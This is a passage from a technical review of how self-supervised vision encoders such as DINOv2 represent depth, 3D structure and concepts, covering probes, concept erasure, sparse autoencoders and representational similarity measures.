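DINOv2 did best at estimating both depth and surface normals. Models that did well at one generally did well at the other, on both rooms and objects, with correlations above 0.82 between all of these tasks. El Banani and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks measure a single capability. Within a single model, depth errors and normal errors are much less closely correlated. For DINOv2 on NYUv2, the correlation was 0.37 across images and only 0.13 across pixels. Some encoders may have richer features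 than others, which would also produce high correlations between many pairs of tasks.

The ranking is also weak evidence about training objectives, because the models differ in other ways, including training data and network design. DINOv2's developers selected its training images using several existing datasets, including NYUv2. Of two CLIP-style models trained on the same captioned images, the vision transformer scored 52.5% on depth and the convolutional network scored 78.1%, so network design matters too, and learning from captions cannot be the whole reason for CLIP's low score.

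### Floor pixels are close

CLIP and MAE gave blurry depth maps, which El Banani and colleagues attribute to rough priors such as "floor pixels are close". Such a prior can work surprisingly well. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, give the geometry for a level camera above flat ground:

$$Z = \frac{fY}{y}$$

Here $Z$ is the distance to a point on the ground, $f$ the focal length in pixels, $Y$ the camera's height and $y$ the number of pixels between the point and the horizon. With a focal length of 500 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres up, a floor point 250 pixels below the horizon is 3 metres away, and a point 100 pixels below the horizon is 7.5 metres away. If people hold their cameras at similar heights and angles, a probe can learn a fairly accurate depth map from each patch's row alone, which a vision transformer supplies in its position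 embeddings.

In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) compared a transformer trained on labels with a copy that had random weights. At layer 8, a linear depth probe on NYUv2 was off by an average of 0.875 metres with the trained network and 1.12 metres with the random one. Even the random network did better than always guessing the average depth, which Sanghavi attributes to position. Training therefore accounts for about 25 centimetres of the improvement over that guess.

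El Banani and colleagues' tables include no untrained network or position-only baseline, so we can't tell how much of CLIP's 52.1% comes from the prior. The NAVI results help because its objects appear in many poses, which makes their depth harder to guess from position. With each object's depth rescaled to run from 0 to 1, DINOv2 got 68.8% of depths within a factor of 1.25 of the true value, and CLIP got 25.0%. A prior about floors seems unlikely to explain that gap.

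A model can legitimately use a point's height in the picture to judge its depth. *DepthCues* (2024), a benchmark that tests image models on six cues people use to judge depth, includes elevation along with shadow, occlusion, perspective, size and texture. But it matters whether the model relates the point to the ground and horizon in that photograph or only to the frame.

Van Dijk and de Croon tested which visual cues MonoDepth, a network trained to estimate depth in driving scenes, uses to judge distance. They pasted cars into street photographs and varied their size and position separately. When they moved a car up the picture without shrinking it, MonoDepth still estimated its distance fairly well. When they shrank the car but left its wheels at the same height, the estimate did not change. They also cropped the photographs to shift the horizon, and the horizon in MonoDepth's depth maps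 moved by only about 70% of the true shift. Its estimates therefore depended partly on the camera being mounted as in the training data. The same manipulations would work on a depth probe for a self-supervised encoder. Without them, a good depth score shows only that the features carry cues to distance in photographs of that kind, not that they represent the scene's three-dimensional layout.

### Matching points across views

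To test consistency, El Banani and colleagues trained nothing. For each point $p$ in one image, they found the two points in the other image with the closest features, $q_0$ and $q_1$, and scored the match by

$$r = 1 - \frac{D(p, q_0)}{D(p, q_1)}$$

where $D$ is cosine distance. If the distances are 0.1 and 0.4, $r$ is 0.75. If $p$ is on a chair leg and two legs in the other image are at distances 0.10 and 0.11, $r$ is about 0.09. The team kept the 1,000 matches with the highest $r$ and used the known geometry to check how many joined the same physical point. The scores therefore describe each encoder's most distinctive matches, and a typical patch would probably do worse.

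As the table shows, most of the models matched objects well across similar viewpoints and badly across different ones. Some decline is inevitable because the two photographs share less visible surface, but its size also depended on the model. Stable Diffusion and DeiT III scored about the same when the views were close, but DeiT III got twice as many matches right at the widest angles. On 1,500 pairs of views from ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans, Stable Diffusion fell from 66.4% for views less than 15° apart to 8.4% for views more than 60° apart. A model's scores on depth and surface normals also predicted its matching less well at wide angles than at narrow ones. El Banani and colleagues conclude that the features are "view-consistent, not 3D consistent".

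The errors suggest that Stable Diffusion's features instead combine the type of part with its place in the picture. The team used these features to match labelled points, such as the tips of the legs, between pictures of different chairs. When the viewpoints differed greatly, legs still matched legs and seat corners matched seat corners, but often the wrong ones. A leg on the right of one picture tended to match the leg on the right of the other, even if it was a different leg. On aeroplanes, the nose and the upright tail fin matched correctly from most angles, but the left and right stabilisers got mixed up. Knowing a part's type and its place in the picture is enough to match a unique part across any change of view, so only repeated parts can test whether the features contain anything more.

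### Where matching and probes disagree

*How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests global structure as well as depth. The probe is a four-block transformer that receives frozen features from four video frames. It predicts the depth in each frame, the camera's movement since the first frame, and the position of every visible point in the first frame's coordinate system.

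On DL3DV, a dataset of large cluttered scenes, DINOv2 had a depth error of 0.534, compared with 0.613 for V-JEPA, a self-supervised video encoder. But DINOv2's error in point positions was 2.81, compared with 1.58 for V-JEPA and 1.05 for the video generator WAN2.1. Halving the width of the probe raised all the errors but didn't change the ranking.

Yet when Huang and colleagues matched points across views by nearest features, DINOv2 did better than V-JEPA and the video generators. They ran this test on CO3Dv2, a set of videos that circle single objects. They argue that feature consistency is therefore a biased measure of 3D awareness. Features from a video model may include how each point is moving in the current frame, which helps a probe reconstruct the scene but makes the features of one point differ between frames. Features from diffusion models, such as WAN2.1, also vary because researchers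 add random noise to the input before extracting them.

The argument against using consistency alone is convincing. DINOv2's low score is harder to interpret, because its features come from one frame at a time and so cannot contain the camera's movement between frames. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they included DINOv2 as a control and that any global structure in its results must come from the probe. V-JEPA and WAN2.1 had already combined the frames. The experiment shows that combining frames helps, but it leaves open how much a single frame's features contribute.

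Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *SeeSE3*, look at that contribution more directly. They take two frames from a video of a static room, with DINOv2 features $z_1$ and $z_2$, and predict the camera's movement as

$$\Delta P \approx W(\varphi(z_2) - \varphi(z_1))$$

The six numbers in $\Delta P$ describe the shift and the rotation, $W$ is a matrix, and $\varphi$ is a small network that processes each frame separately. The score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. DINOv2 scored −0.28 without $\varphi$. With it, the score rose to about 0.65, averaged over three rooms.

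Chen and colleagues conclude that self-supervised models form a representation of 3D space that a suitable probe can decode, but their results across 707 ScanNet scenes are more modest. The method beat guessing the average in only 31% of scenes, and $R^2$ exceeded 0.3 in 3%. Predicting the camera's absolute position in the room failed completely. They also trained DINOv2 four times with identical settings, and $R^2$ ranged from 0.08 to 0.35. Single-frame features can evidently be used to estimate camera movement, but not reliably.

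### Normals in a shared frame

Segre, Hirschorn and Avidan (2025), in *Multi-View Foundation Models*, modify an encoder to process several views of a scene together. They add attention layers that let each patch draw on patches from the other views, and train the network so that patches showing the same point have matching features. They note that rewarding consistency alone could make the features collapse, so the loss measures how far the best match is from the correct location. A second term keeps the features close to the original ones.

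On held-out indoor scenes, the average matching error of a small DINOv2 fell from 0.103 to 0.025 (as a normalised distance in the image). Most of this gain did not depend on seeing the other views, since fine-tuning on the same matches with each image still processed separately reduced the error to 0.035. Single images therefore contain much of the information that matching requires, but DINOv2's original training left it in a form that matching by nearest features does not capture.

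Segre and colleagues also changed the test of surface normals. In the usual version, the probe gives directions relative to the camera, so the normal of a tabletop changes when the camera tilts. In theirs, the probe receives several views and must give all directions relative to the first camera, so the tabletop has the same normal in every picture. The error on NAVI objects was 56.0° with DINOv2 and 32.2° with the modified encoder. Three methods that add 3D information in training but still process images one at a time, including *Splat and Distill* (Shavin and Benaim, 2026), had errors between 51.0° and 54.8°.

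This is a better test of shared structure than ordinary normals, because the probe has to account for how the cameras differ. Segre and colleagues take the result as evidence that their features encode a coherent 3D structure. However, the full version of their encoder receives each camera's position and direction as input, and DINOv2 does not. Ordinary normals can be converted into shared ones by a rotation if the second camera's direction is known, so part of the gain may come from that input. Segre and colleagues also built a version without camera positions, which matched points almost as well, but they report no normals results for it.

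Their results also support Huang and colleagues' warning about consistency. VGGT is a network trained to reconstruct scenes in 3D, and it builds on DINOv2. When Segre and colleagues matched indoor points by VGGT's encoder features, the error was 0.114, slightly worse than for DINOv2 itself. With VGGT's own decoder it was 0.033. The geometry was in the features, but their nearest neighbours did not reveal it. (On a more varied set of scenes, VGGT's encoder did beat DINOv2.)

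### Separating views from space

Features that describe only what is visible from one position can still score well on ordinary tests of depth or surface normals. El Banani and colleagues raise the possibility that encoders hold a series of such view-specific representations. Matching points across views doesn't settle the question, because it can succeed by recognising parts and can fail even when a decoder could recover the geometry. To distinguish these possibilities, an experiment must test the probe on viewpoints that were not in its training data.

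*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) comes closest. Ding rendered scenes with a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor, and adjusted the camera so that the centres of the spheres always fell on the same two pixels. Ding trained a linear probe to predict the viewing direction, using cameras on circular paths, and tested it on new scenes with cameras on elliptical paths that partly left the range of the training cameras. A baseline network received only measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows.

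Within the training range, the baseline was off by 2.4° and the probe on DINOv2 by 2.6°, so accuracy there does not show that the features hold more information than the baseline's measurements. Outside that range, the baseline's error rose to 63.4° (random guessing gives 90°), while the errors for DINOv2 and MAE were 6.8° and 6.2°. Their features therefore carry information about direction that generalizes to new camera positions. This information may still consist of cues in the picture, such as shading or the pattern of the floor, which the baseline did not measure. However, DINOv2's probe failed outside the training range for cylinders, and with scans of real household objects, even probes trained on a single scene did not generalize to new camera positions.

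In a harder test, a linear probe would classify a marked chair leg as being on the chair's own left or right. Researchers would train the probe on equal numbers of photographs taken from the front and from behind, then test it on new chairs photographed from the front, from behind and from the side. The encoder would receive one photograph at a time, without camera positions.

The chair's left legs appear on the right of the picture when seen from the front and on the left when seen from behind. If the features record only the type of part and its place in the picture, the probe will be right about half the time from every direction. If they hold a separate code for each viewpoint, the probe can do well from the front and from behind, but should fall to about half from the side. If they record where the leg is on the chair, the probe should do well from all three directions. As in Ding's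 experiment, success on the side views would count as evidence of a three-dimensional representation only if a baseline that uses only measured outlines and positions failed on them.

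## Concepts as directions in feature space

The weights of a linear probe, such as one for left chair legs, form a vector with the same number of dimensions as the embedding, so they define a direction in feature space. Embeddings that lie further along this direction get higher scores. Many researchers suspect that the encoder itself uses such directions, building its features by adding up one direction for each concept in the image. This is called the linear representation hypothesis.

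### Three claims about a direction

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, give the hypothesis an exact form. A feature vector $a$ of $d$ numbers satisfies it if

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{c} z_i D_i$$

where $D_1, \ldots, D_c$ are directions of length 1 and three conditions hold. There are far more directions than dimensions ($c \gg d$). Any two directions are nearly at right angles, so $|D_i \cdot D_j| \le \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$. At most $k$ of the coefficients $z_i$ differ from zero, with $k$ far smaller than $c$. The features of a patch on a brown rabbit might be 3 × "rabbit" + 2 × "brown" + 1 × "fur", with thousands of other coefficients at zero.

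In 768 dimensions, at most 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. Nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other, so a large "rabbit" coefficient slightly changes the score along every direction that is not quite perpendicular to "rabbit". Sparsity limits this interference because few coefficients are active at once.

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" loosely. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) applies it only to the idea that concepts are linear, and treats the crowding of many sparse directions into few dimensions as a separate hypothesis, called superposition. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) combine the two ideas and note that meeting the three conditions does not guarantee that any direction matches a concept people would recognise.

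Someone who reports that an encoder "has a snow direction" may mean only that a linear probe can predict snow from the encoder's features. Or they may mean that removing the features' component along that direction changes some behaviour, or that the features are sums of directions, one of which represents snow. These claims need different evidence and can involve different directions.

### Removing a concept

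*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a test of whether a property found by probes affects a model's behaviour, using the language model BERT. The test removes a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's internal vectors, passes the altered vectors to the layer that predicts words, and measures how much the predictions change. Properties that probes could predict accurately often mattered little for predicting words.

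The removal step is called concept erasure. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that removes a concept while changing the features as little as possible, measured by the average squared change. For a yes-or-no concept it comes to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{w \cdot (x - \mu)}{w \cdot s}\, s, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1} s$$

Here $\mu$ is the average feature vector and $\Sigma$ is the features' covariance matrix. The vector $s$ contains each feature's covariance with the label and points from the average of one group towards the average of the other. The formula measures the concept along $w$ and then moves the feature vector along $s$.

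Suppose four photographs have embeddings of two numbers each, and two of the photographs show snow. The embeddings of the snowy photographs average (2, 0) and the others average (−2, 0), so $s$ points along the first axis. Because the two numbers are correlated, the best linear predictor of snow uses both of them. Its direction is $\Sigma^{-1}s$, which here gives the first number minus the second. LEACE subtracts this difference from the first number.

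| Photograph | Before | First number minus second | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | (4, 2) | 2 | (2, 2) |
| Snow | (0, −2) | 2 | (−2, −2) |
| No snow | (−1, 1) | −2 | (1, 1) |
| No snow | (−3, −1) | −2 | (−1, −1) |

Both groups now average (0, 0). Setting the first number to zero would also have made the averages equal, but the average squared change would have been 6.5 instead of 4. A probe's weights may not point in the direction that a concept adds to the features. In this example, snow shifts the embeddings along (1, 0), while the best probe's weights point along (1, −1). The two directions are the same if the features have mean zero, equal variance and no correlations. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that in this case, subtracting the component along one direction has the same effect as LEACE.

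After the erasure, no linear probe can reach a lower average log loss than one that always answers 50%, but some information about snow survives. Both snowy points lie further from the origin than the others, so a non-linear probe could still get all four right. Even a linear rule, "snow if the two numbers add up to more than 3", gets three of the four right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) tests erased features with non-linear probes for this reason, and warns that some linear scores can still help rank examples even when the averages are equal.

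If erasing $s$ changes nothing, the reason may therefore be that it left a trace that later layers can read. Any change it does cause may come from removing too much. If most of the snowy photographs show huskies, $s$ also contains part of the difference between huskies and other dogs, and erasing it could hurt a breed classifier that doesn't use snow.

### Used to produce what?

BERT predicts words, so researchers can test whether erasing a concept from its features changes those predictions. A frozen self-supervised image encoder outputs only feature vectors, which any erasure changes. Saying that "the encoder uses snow" therefore means little without specifying an output computed from those vectors, such as a depth map, a breed label or a ranking of similar photographs.

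Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, define the effect of changing a concept $C$ from $c$ to $c'$ as

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = c')] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = c)]$$

The notation $do(C = c')$ means setting the concept $C$ to $c'$, rather than selecting examples that already have that value. The function $f$ is the prediction under study. For an image encoder, $f$ has to include whatever the researcher attaches to the encoder, such as a classifier or probe. The concept "snow" might therefore have a large effect on a habitat classifier and none on a depth probe, even though both use the same features.

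The result also depends on where in the network the removal takes place, as Wang and Lu (2026) found in *Inference Dynamics*. They studied two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and a Base-sized vision transformer, on pictures with misleading cues, such as birds whose species tends to go with a land or water background. For each picture they made a copy without the cue and ran the classifier on both. They then took the original run, replaced the internal vectors at the cue's location in one layer with those from the copy, and let the remaining layers finish. Their score is

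$$W = \frac{\text{original score} - \text{score after the swap}}{\text{original score} - \text{score of the copy}}$$

where each score is the classifier's output for the class it first predicted. If $W$ is 1, the swap undoes the cue's whole effect, and if $W$ is 0, it undoes none of it. In 86–93% of the pictures, $W$ fell to a low level at some layer and stayed there. The median point was between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. In 80–89% of pictures, the cue's effect on the internal vectors had spread beyond its original location before $W$ fell.

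Wang and Lu describe this as classifiers that keep using cues after their removal. But the cue was still in the input picture, and earlier layers had copied information about it elsewhere before the swap. Some of this is inevitable in the transformer, because the swap leaves the class token unchanged and such a classifier normally takes its answer from that token. A swap after the last layer therefore could not change the prediction. The useful finding is how early local removal stops working. Erasing a concept in the last third of a network may have no effect even if the prediction depends on that concept.

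### Finding directions without labels

Probes and erasure both need someone to choose a concept and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder instead searches a large collection of features for directions that could account for them. It is a small network with an encoder of its own, which turns a feature vector $a$ into a longer list of activations $z$, and a decoder that rebuilds $a$ from them:

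$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}(a - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and $b_{pre}$ is typically a central point of the training features. Each entry of $z$ is a unit, and each unit has a column of $W_{dec}$, which is its direction. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every activation, so a unit stays at zero unless activating it improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

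A sparse autoencoder is trained to produce sparse activations, so finding them is not evidence that the encoder's features are sparse. Suppose an encoder represented the time on a clock face as a point on a circle. An autoencoder with twelve units, only one of which could be active at a time, would divide the circle into twelve arcs. Each unit would respond to a narrow range of times and could get a sensible name, such as "about three o'clock", even though the encoder represents time continuously.

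Two training runs on the same features can also produce different dictionaries. Fel and colleagues used a version that requires each direction to be a weighted average of real feature vectors, which makes the runs agree more closely. The directions could still be wrong, since the constraint could lead every run to the same mistake.

To name a unit, a person or a language model usually looks at the few images that activate it most and describes what they share. Because these images are extreme cases, the name can leave out weaker responses. A unit named "beagle" because it responds strongly to ten pictures of beagles may also respond weakly to thousands of pictures of brown furniture.

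### A dictionary for DINOv2

Fel and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 32,000 units on DINOv2 Base features from about 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. Each photograph yields 256 patch vectors and five extra vectors that don't correspond to any patch (the class token and four registers). The autoencoder could use about eight units per vector, and its reconstructions accounted for more than 88% of the variance.

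To see which units matter for a task, Fel and colleagues rewrote linear probes in terms of the dictionary. If a probe has weights $w$, its score for $a$ is roughly $\sum_i z_i (D_i \cdot w)$, so a unit's importance is its average activation multiplied by $D_i \cdot w$. For segmentation, the 50 most important units all followed the outlines of objects. The units for depth fell into three main groups, which responded to perspective lines, soft shadows and changes in texture. Classification used much more of the dictionary, though Fel and colleagues note that this is probably because it has more outputs. Hundreds of units were active only on the registers and seemed to respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting and motion blur.

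For rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three units most important for naming the animal was active across the picture except on the animal, and became inactive when the animal was removed. Someone naming this unit from a map of its activations would probably call it "grass" or "background". Because of attention, a unit can be active in one part of an image in response to something in another part.

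These results show which directions the probes rely on. Fel and colleagues did not establish by this method that DINOv2's own layers use them, and they also found several patterns that fit the linear representation hypothesis badly:

- Three units were active throughout the dataset, and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. The hypothesis expects each unit to be active rarely.
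- The directions were more similar to one another than random directions would be, and those that mattered for one task were especially similar.
- Some pairs pointed in nearly opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black.
- Within a photograph, the patch vectors formed a connected, low-dimensional set, even after the team removed the part that encodes position.

The autoencoder may be responsible for some of this. Its activations cannot be negative, so if the features contain a single axis from black to white, the dictionary needs two opposite directions to cover it. Fel and colleagues note that training on squared error also places more directions where the features vary most. The rule that every direction must be an average of real features may also push the directions closer together. The last pattern is better evidence because the team found it in the features without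 using the dictionary.

### Regions instead of directions

Fel and colleagues propose an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It sorts reference points, called archetypes, into groups such as animals, colours and textures. A feature vector is a sum over a few active groups $S$:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j \alpha_{ij} A_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

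The $A_{ij}$ are the archetypes in group $i$, and the weights within each active group add to one. A patch of fur might be 70% brown and 30% white within the colour group, and entirely rabbit within the animal group. The possible mixtures in each group fill a bounded region with the archetypes at its corners. The set of all sums formed by taking one point from each region is called the Minkowski sum.

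The two hypotheses predict different results from steering, in which a researcher changes a feature vector to strengthen a concept. If brown is a direction, the researcher can keep strengthening it by moving the vector further that way. If brown is an archetype, the effect should peak when the vector reaches the archetype, and moving further in the same direction should make the vector less like anything the encoder normally produces.

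The main theoretical argument starts from attention. Each attention head (one of several attention steps that run in parallel in a layer) outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that add up to one. The layer adds up these outputs, so the result has the required form, a sum of weighted averages. However, the vectors come from the image being processed, so the argument does not show that different images share archetypes such as "rabbit". The layer also adds its input back in and applies another small network, and the proof does not cover these steps.

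Fel and colleagues call their experimental evidence preliminary. With as few as ten archetypes per image, they reconstructed patch vectors more accurately than the autoencoder did. But they chose the ten for each image separately, while the autoencoder had to use one dictionary for all images, and a few points can be expected to reconstruct a low-dimensional set well. They also found that a straight line between two patch vectors soon leaves the region where real features lie, while a path through nearest neighbours stays close to it, but such a path passes through real features by construction. The straight-line result, however, is evidence against the idea that any mixture of two patches is a plausible patch.

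Even if the hypothesis is true, a layer's features alone may not be enough to identify the groups. For example, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles and also of three line segments, so the hexagon doesn't determine which shapes produced it. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to choose between such decompositions.

### Testing the names of units

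Chiaburu and colleagues tested how well people and language models can describe the units. They trained 27 autoencoders, one for each combination of three designs, three image encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer) and three photograph collections. For each unit they tested, they took the ten images that activated it most and had a model caption 16 squares of each image. They gave a language model the captions and activations for five of these images, and it wrote an explanation of the unit. It then used that explanation to predict the activations for the other five and for five random images. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

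This test is stricter than looking at top examples because the explanation has to work on images that weren't used to write it, including some that may not activate the unit at all. The autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for 89–99% of the variance in the features, but their average scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. In one check, shuffling the captions lowered the score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions carry relevant information. They also lose detail, and a low score may reflect a poor caption rather than a meaningless unit. In a survey about two units, "branches" and "water", the language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, but with only 14 images, the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

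Standard measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with these scores or with each other. The autoencoders with fewer active units also had more similar directions, whereas under the linear representation hypothesis sparse activations and nearly perpendicular directions should occur together. However, the design of each of the three autoencoders almost fixed its share of active units, at about 50%, 20% and 1%, so the correlation may reflect other differences between the designs.

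In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) looked for anatomical concepts in the features of 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. The features came from DINOv3, the biomedical encoder BiomedParse, and a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. They trained 96 autoencoders on each set of features and tested how well the units could predict anatomy in scans from three institutions that they had kept out of training.

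As a control, the random copy shows that sparse autoencoders can reconstruct features well even when the features contain little of interest. Autoencoders reconstructed its features with an $R^2$ of up to 0.915, compared with at most 0.841 for DINOv3. But its units scored only 0.61–0.65 on anatomy, where guessing would score 0.5 and the full features of DINOv3 and BiomedParse scored 0.91. Wesp and colleagues also report that ten units recovered 82.4% of DINOv3's score and 87.8% of BiomedParse's, or about 0.75 and 0.80. These percentages overstate the result, because guessing would recover 55%.

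A vision-language model named each unit using five of its top images and information about the scan, including the anatomy it showed. A second copy of the model, given the same images, picked the right description from five for 170 of 250 DINOv3 units and 141 of 250 BiomedParse units, where guessing would give 50. The names fit those images, but the team had chosen the units for consistent organ labels, supplied the anatomy to the model that wrote the names, and did not test the names on other images. The gap between the trained encoders and the random copy is better evidence for anatomical structure. Only the DINOv3 results are relevant to learning without labels, because DINOv3 is the only encoder that Wesp and colleagues describe as self-supervised.

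### Written words in image-only models

The directions discussed so far represent things that a picture shows. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked whether encoders trained without captions also place written words according to their meaning. They printed 1,481 words and names, along with 80 invented words, on the same 96 photographs. To find a word's direction, they took the embedding of each photograph with the word on it and subtracted the embedding of the same photograph with scrambled lettering. They then averaged these differences over the 96 photographs and subtracted the average for the whole vocabulary.

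They then looked up each word's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. The table gives the share of neighbours in the same category (for nouns) or industry (for brands) as the word, and the share of words whose partner was among the ten. DINOv3-H is a large model trained to imitate DINOv3-7B, and Qwen3 is a text model given the words as text.

| Model | Nouns (%) | Brands (%) | Capital of a country (%) | Synonym (%) | Word one letter away (%) |
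|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B | 30.8 | 33.4 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 62.0 |
| DINOv3-H | 26.9 | 35.1 | 60.0 | 6.0 | 60.7 |
| CLIP, Base | 29.7 | 34.3 | 55.0 | 20.0 | 85.3 |
| DINOv2, largest | 18.1 | 17.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 36.7 |
| Untrained transformer | 18.3 | 18.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 71.1 | 74.3 | 96.7 | 74.0 | 24.0 |
| Chance | 16.4 | 16.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Some of this could have come from words that look alike. "Germany" and "Berlin" look quite different, but brands or animals might share typical letters. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore sorted the nouns and the brands into four groups by spelling and chose them so that every category was equally common in each group. Pairs related in meaning shared barely more letters than random pairs of the same lengths. In the two large DINOv3 models, the grouping by category was stronger than in any of 2,000 shuffles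 of the labels among words of similar length. The untrained transformer shows how far visual form alone can go, and it finds almost no capitals, so letter shape cannot plausibly explain the 60%.

Spelling still strongly affects distance. For "torch", the team compared the synonym "flashlight" with "touch", which differs by one letter. In DINOv3-7B, the synonym was closer in only 17 of 150 such cases. The shift from country to capital was fairly consistent in direction, but adding it to a country's vector found the capital no better than searching near the country itself. The evidence that related words are neighbours is much stronger than the evidence for a usable "capital of" direction.

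Directions for written words also align with the embeddings of matching photographs. Gjølbye and colleagues compared the direction for each written class name, such as "tiger", with the average embedding of photographs of that class, after subtracting the average over 1,000 classes. In DINOv3-H, the correct class was the closest of the 1,000 for more than half of the 200 names tested. Using only photographs without detectable text made almost no difference, so labels in the photographs do not explain the match. In DINOv3-7B, the correct class had a median rank of 154, and Gjølbye and colleagues cannot explain why the larger model did worse.

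The study's results don't show where the structure comes from. In DINOv3's Instagram images, words can appear next to the things they name and next to other words. A travel poster can show "Germany" and "Berlin" together, for example, so a model trained without captions can still be exposed to language. The study also measured only embeddings, so it shows that word meaning affects the geometry of DINOv3's features, but not whether a classifier or chatbot that uses those features would respond to the meaning of a sign in a photograph.

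## Measuring similarity between feature spaces

Researchers can't compare two encoders' embeddings number by number, because the embeddings may differ in length and a number in one has no counterpart in the other. Instead, they run the same images through both encoders and check whether the images are related to one another in the same way in each space. For example, both encoders may place photographs of beagles close to photographs of bassets.

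### Three measures of agreement

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, starts from the distance between every two images. With $n$ images there are $n(n-1)/2$ distances in each space, and the score is the correlation between the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}\big(D_A(i,j),\, D_B(i,j)\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j$$

Here $D_A(i,j)$ is the distance between images $i$ and $j$ in space A. Many researchers use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances.

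Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) became a standard measure for neural networks after Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the embeddings from the two encoders, with one row per image and every column shifted to have mean zero. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

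where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a table's squared entries. Apart from a constant factor, $X^\top Y$ lists the covariance of every feature in one space with every feature in the other. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the $k$ images closest to each image, $N_A(i)$ in one space and $N_B(i)$ in the other:

$$\mathrm{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

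The table shows which changes to one of the spaces can alter each score, assuming Euclidean distances and a rank correlation for RSA.

| Change to one space | RSA | Linear CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate it, shift it or enlarge it uniformly | No | No | No |
| Stretch it along one feature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distort the distances but keep their order | No | Yes | No |
| Rearrange distant groups but keep each image's neighbours | Yes | Yes | No |

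For example, if one encoder places four photographs at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line and another places them at 0, 1, 9 and 49, the six pairwise distances have the same order in both spaces, so RSA and neighbour overlap are both 1, while CKA is 0.94. If a collection contains two photographs each of a hundred dogs, and both encoders place each photograph nearest to the other photograph of the same dog, the overlap at $k = 1$ is 1 however differently the encoders arrange the dogs.

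The stretching row matters partly because duplicated features also change RSA and CKA, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out. An encoder that stored its "fur" feature ten times would hold no extra information, but fur would have more weight in every distance between embeddings.

### What cosine similarity discards

Comparisons between encoders often use cosine similarity, or scale every embedding to length 1 first. Either way, the lengths drop out.

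In *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) studied what information the lengths of embedding vectors carry. They trained SimCLR and SimSiam, a related method without negatives, on small photographs in ten classes. New photographs of the same classes got slightly shorter vectors than the training photographs, and photographs from a different dataset got much shorter ones. A nearest-neighbour classifier was more accurate on images with longer vectors, and people agreed more about how to label those images.

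The explanation lies in the training objective. A loss based on cosine similarity depends only on angles, so its gradient is at right angles to the embedding $z_i$. For the part that pulls a positive pair together, the gradient's length is

$$\frac{\sin\phi}{\|z_i\|}$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two embeddings. A step at right angles to a vector always makes it longer, just as the hypotenuse is longer than either other side. Embeddings of common kinds of image receive more of these steps and grow more. Long vectors are also harder to turn. With a learning rate of 1 and a partner at right angles, one step turns a vector of length 2 by 14°, but a vector of length 10 by only 0.6°.

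In actual training, embedding length tracks familiarity less closely, because all images share the encoder's weights and most training includes a penalty that shrinks them. SimSiam's embeddings can even get shorter during training. Length is therefore a rough sign of how familiar an image is to the encoder, not a calibrated measure of confidence. Still, two encoders could produce identical cosine similarities for every pair of photographs but differ in which photographs their embedding lengths mark as unusual.

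### Scores that rise without any similarity

A raw similarity score is hard to interpret without a null baseline, the score a measure gives when the two spaces are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this baseline can be far from zero and depends on the number of features (width) and the number of layers (depth).

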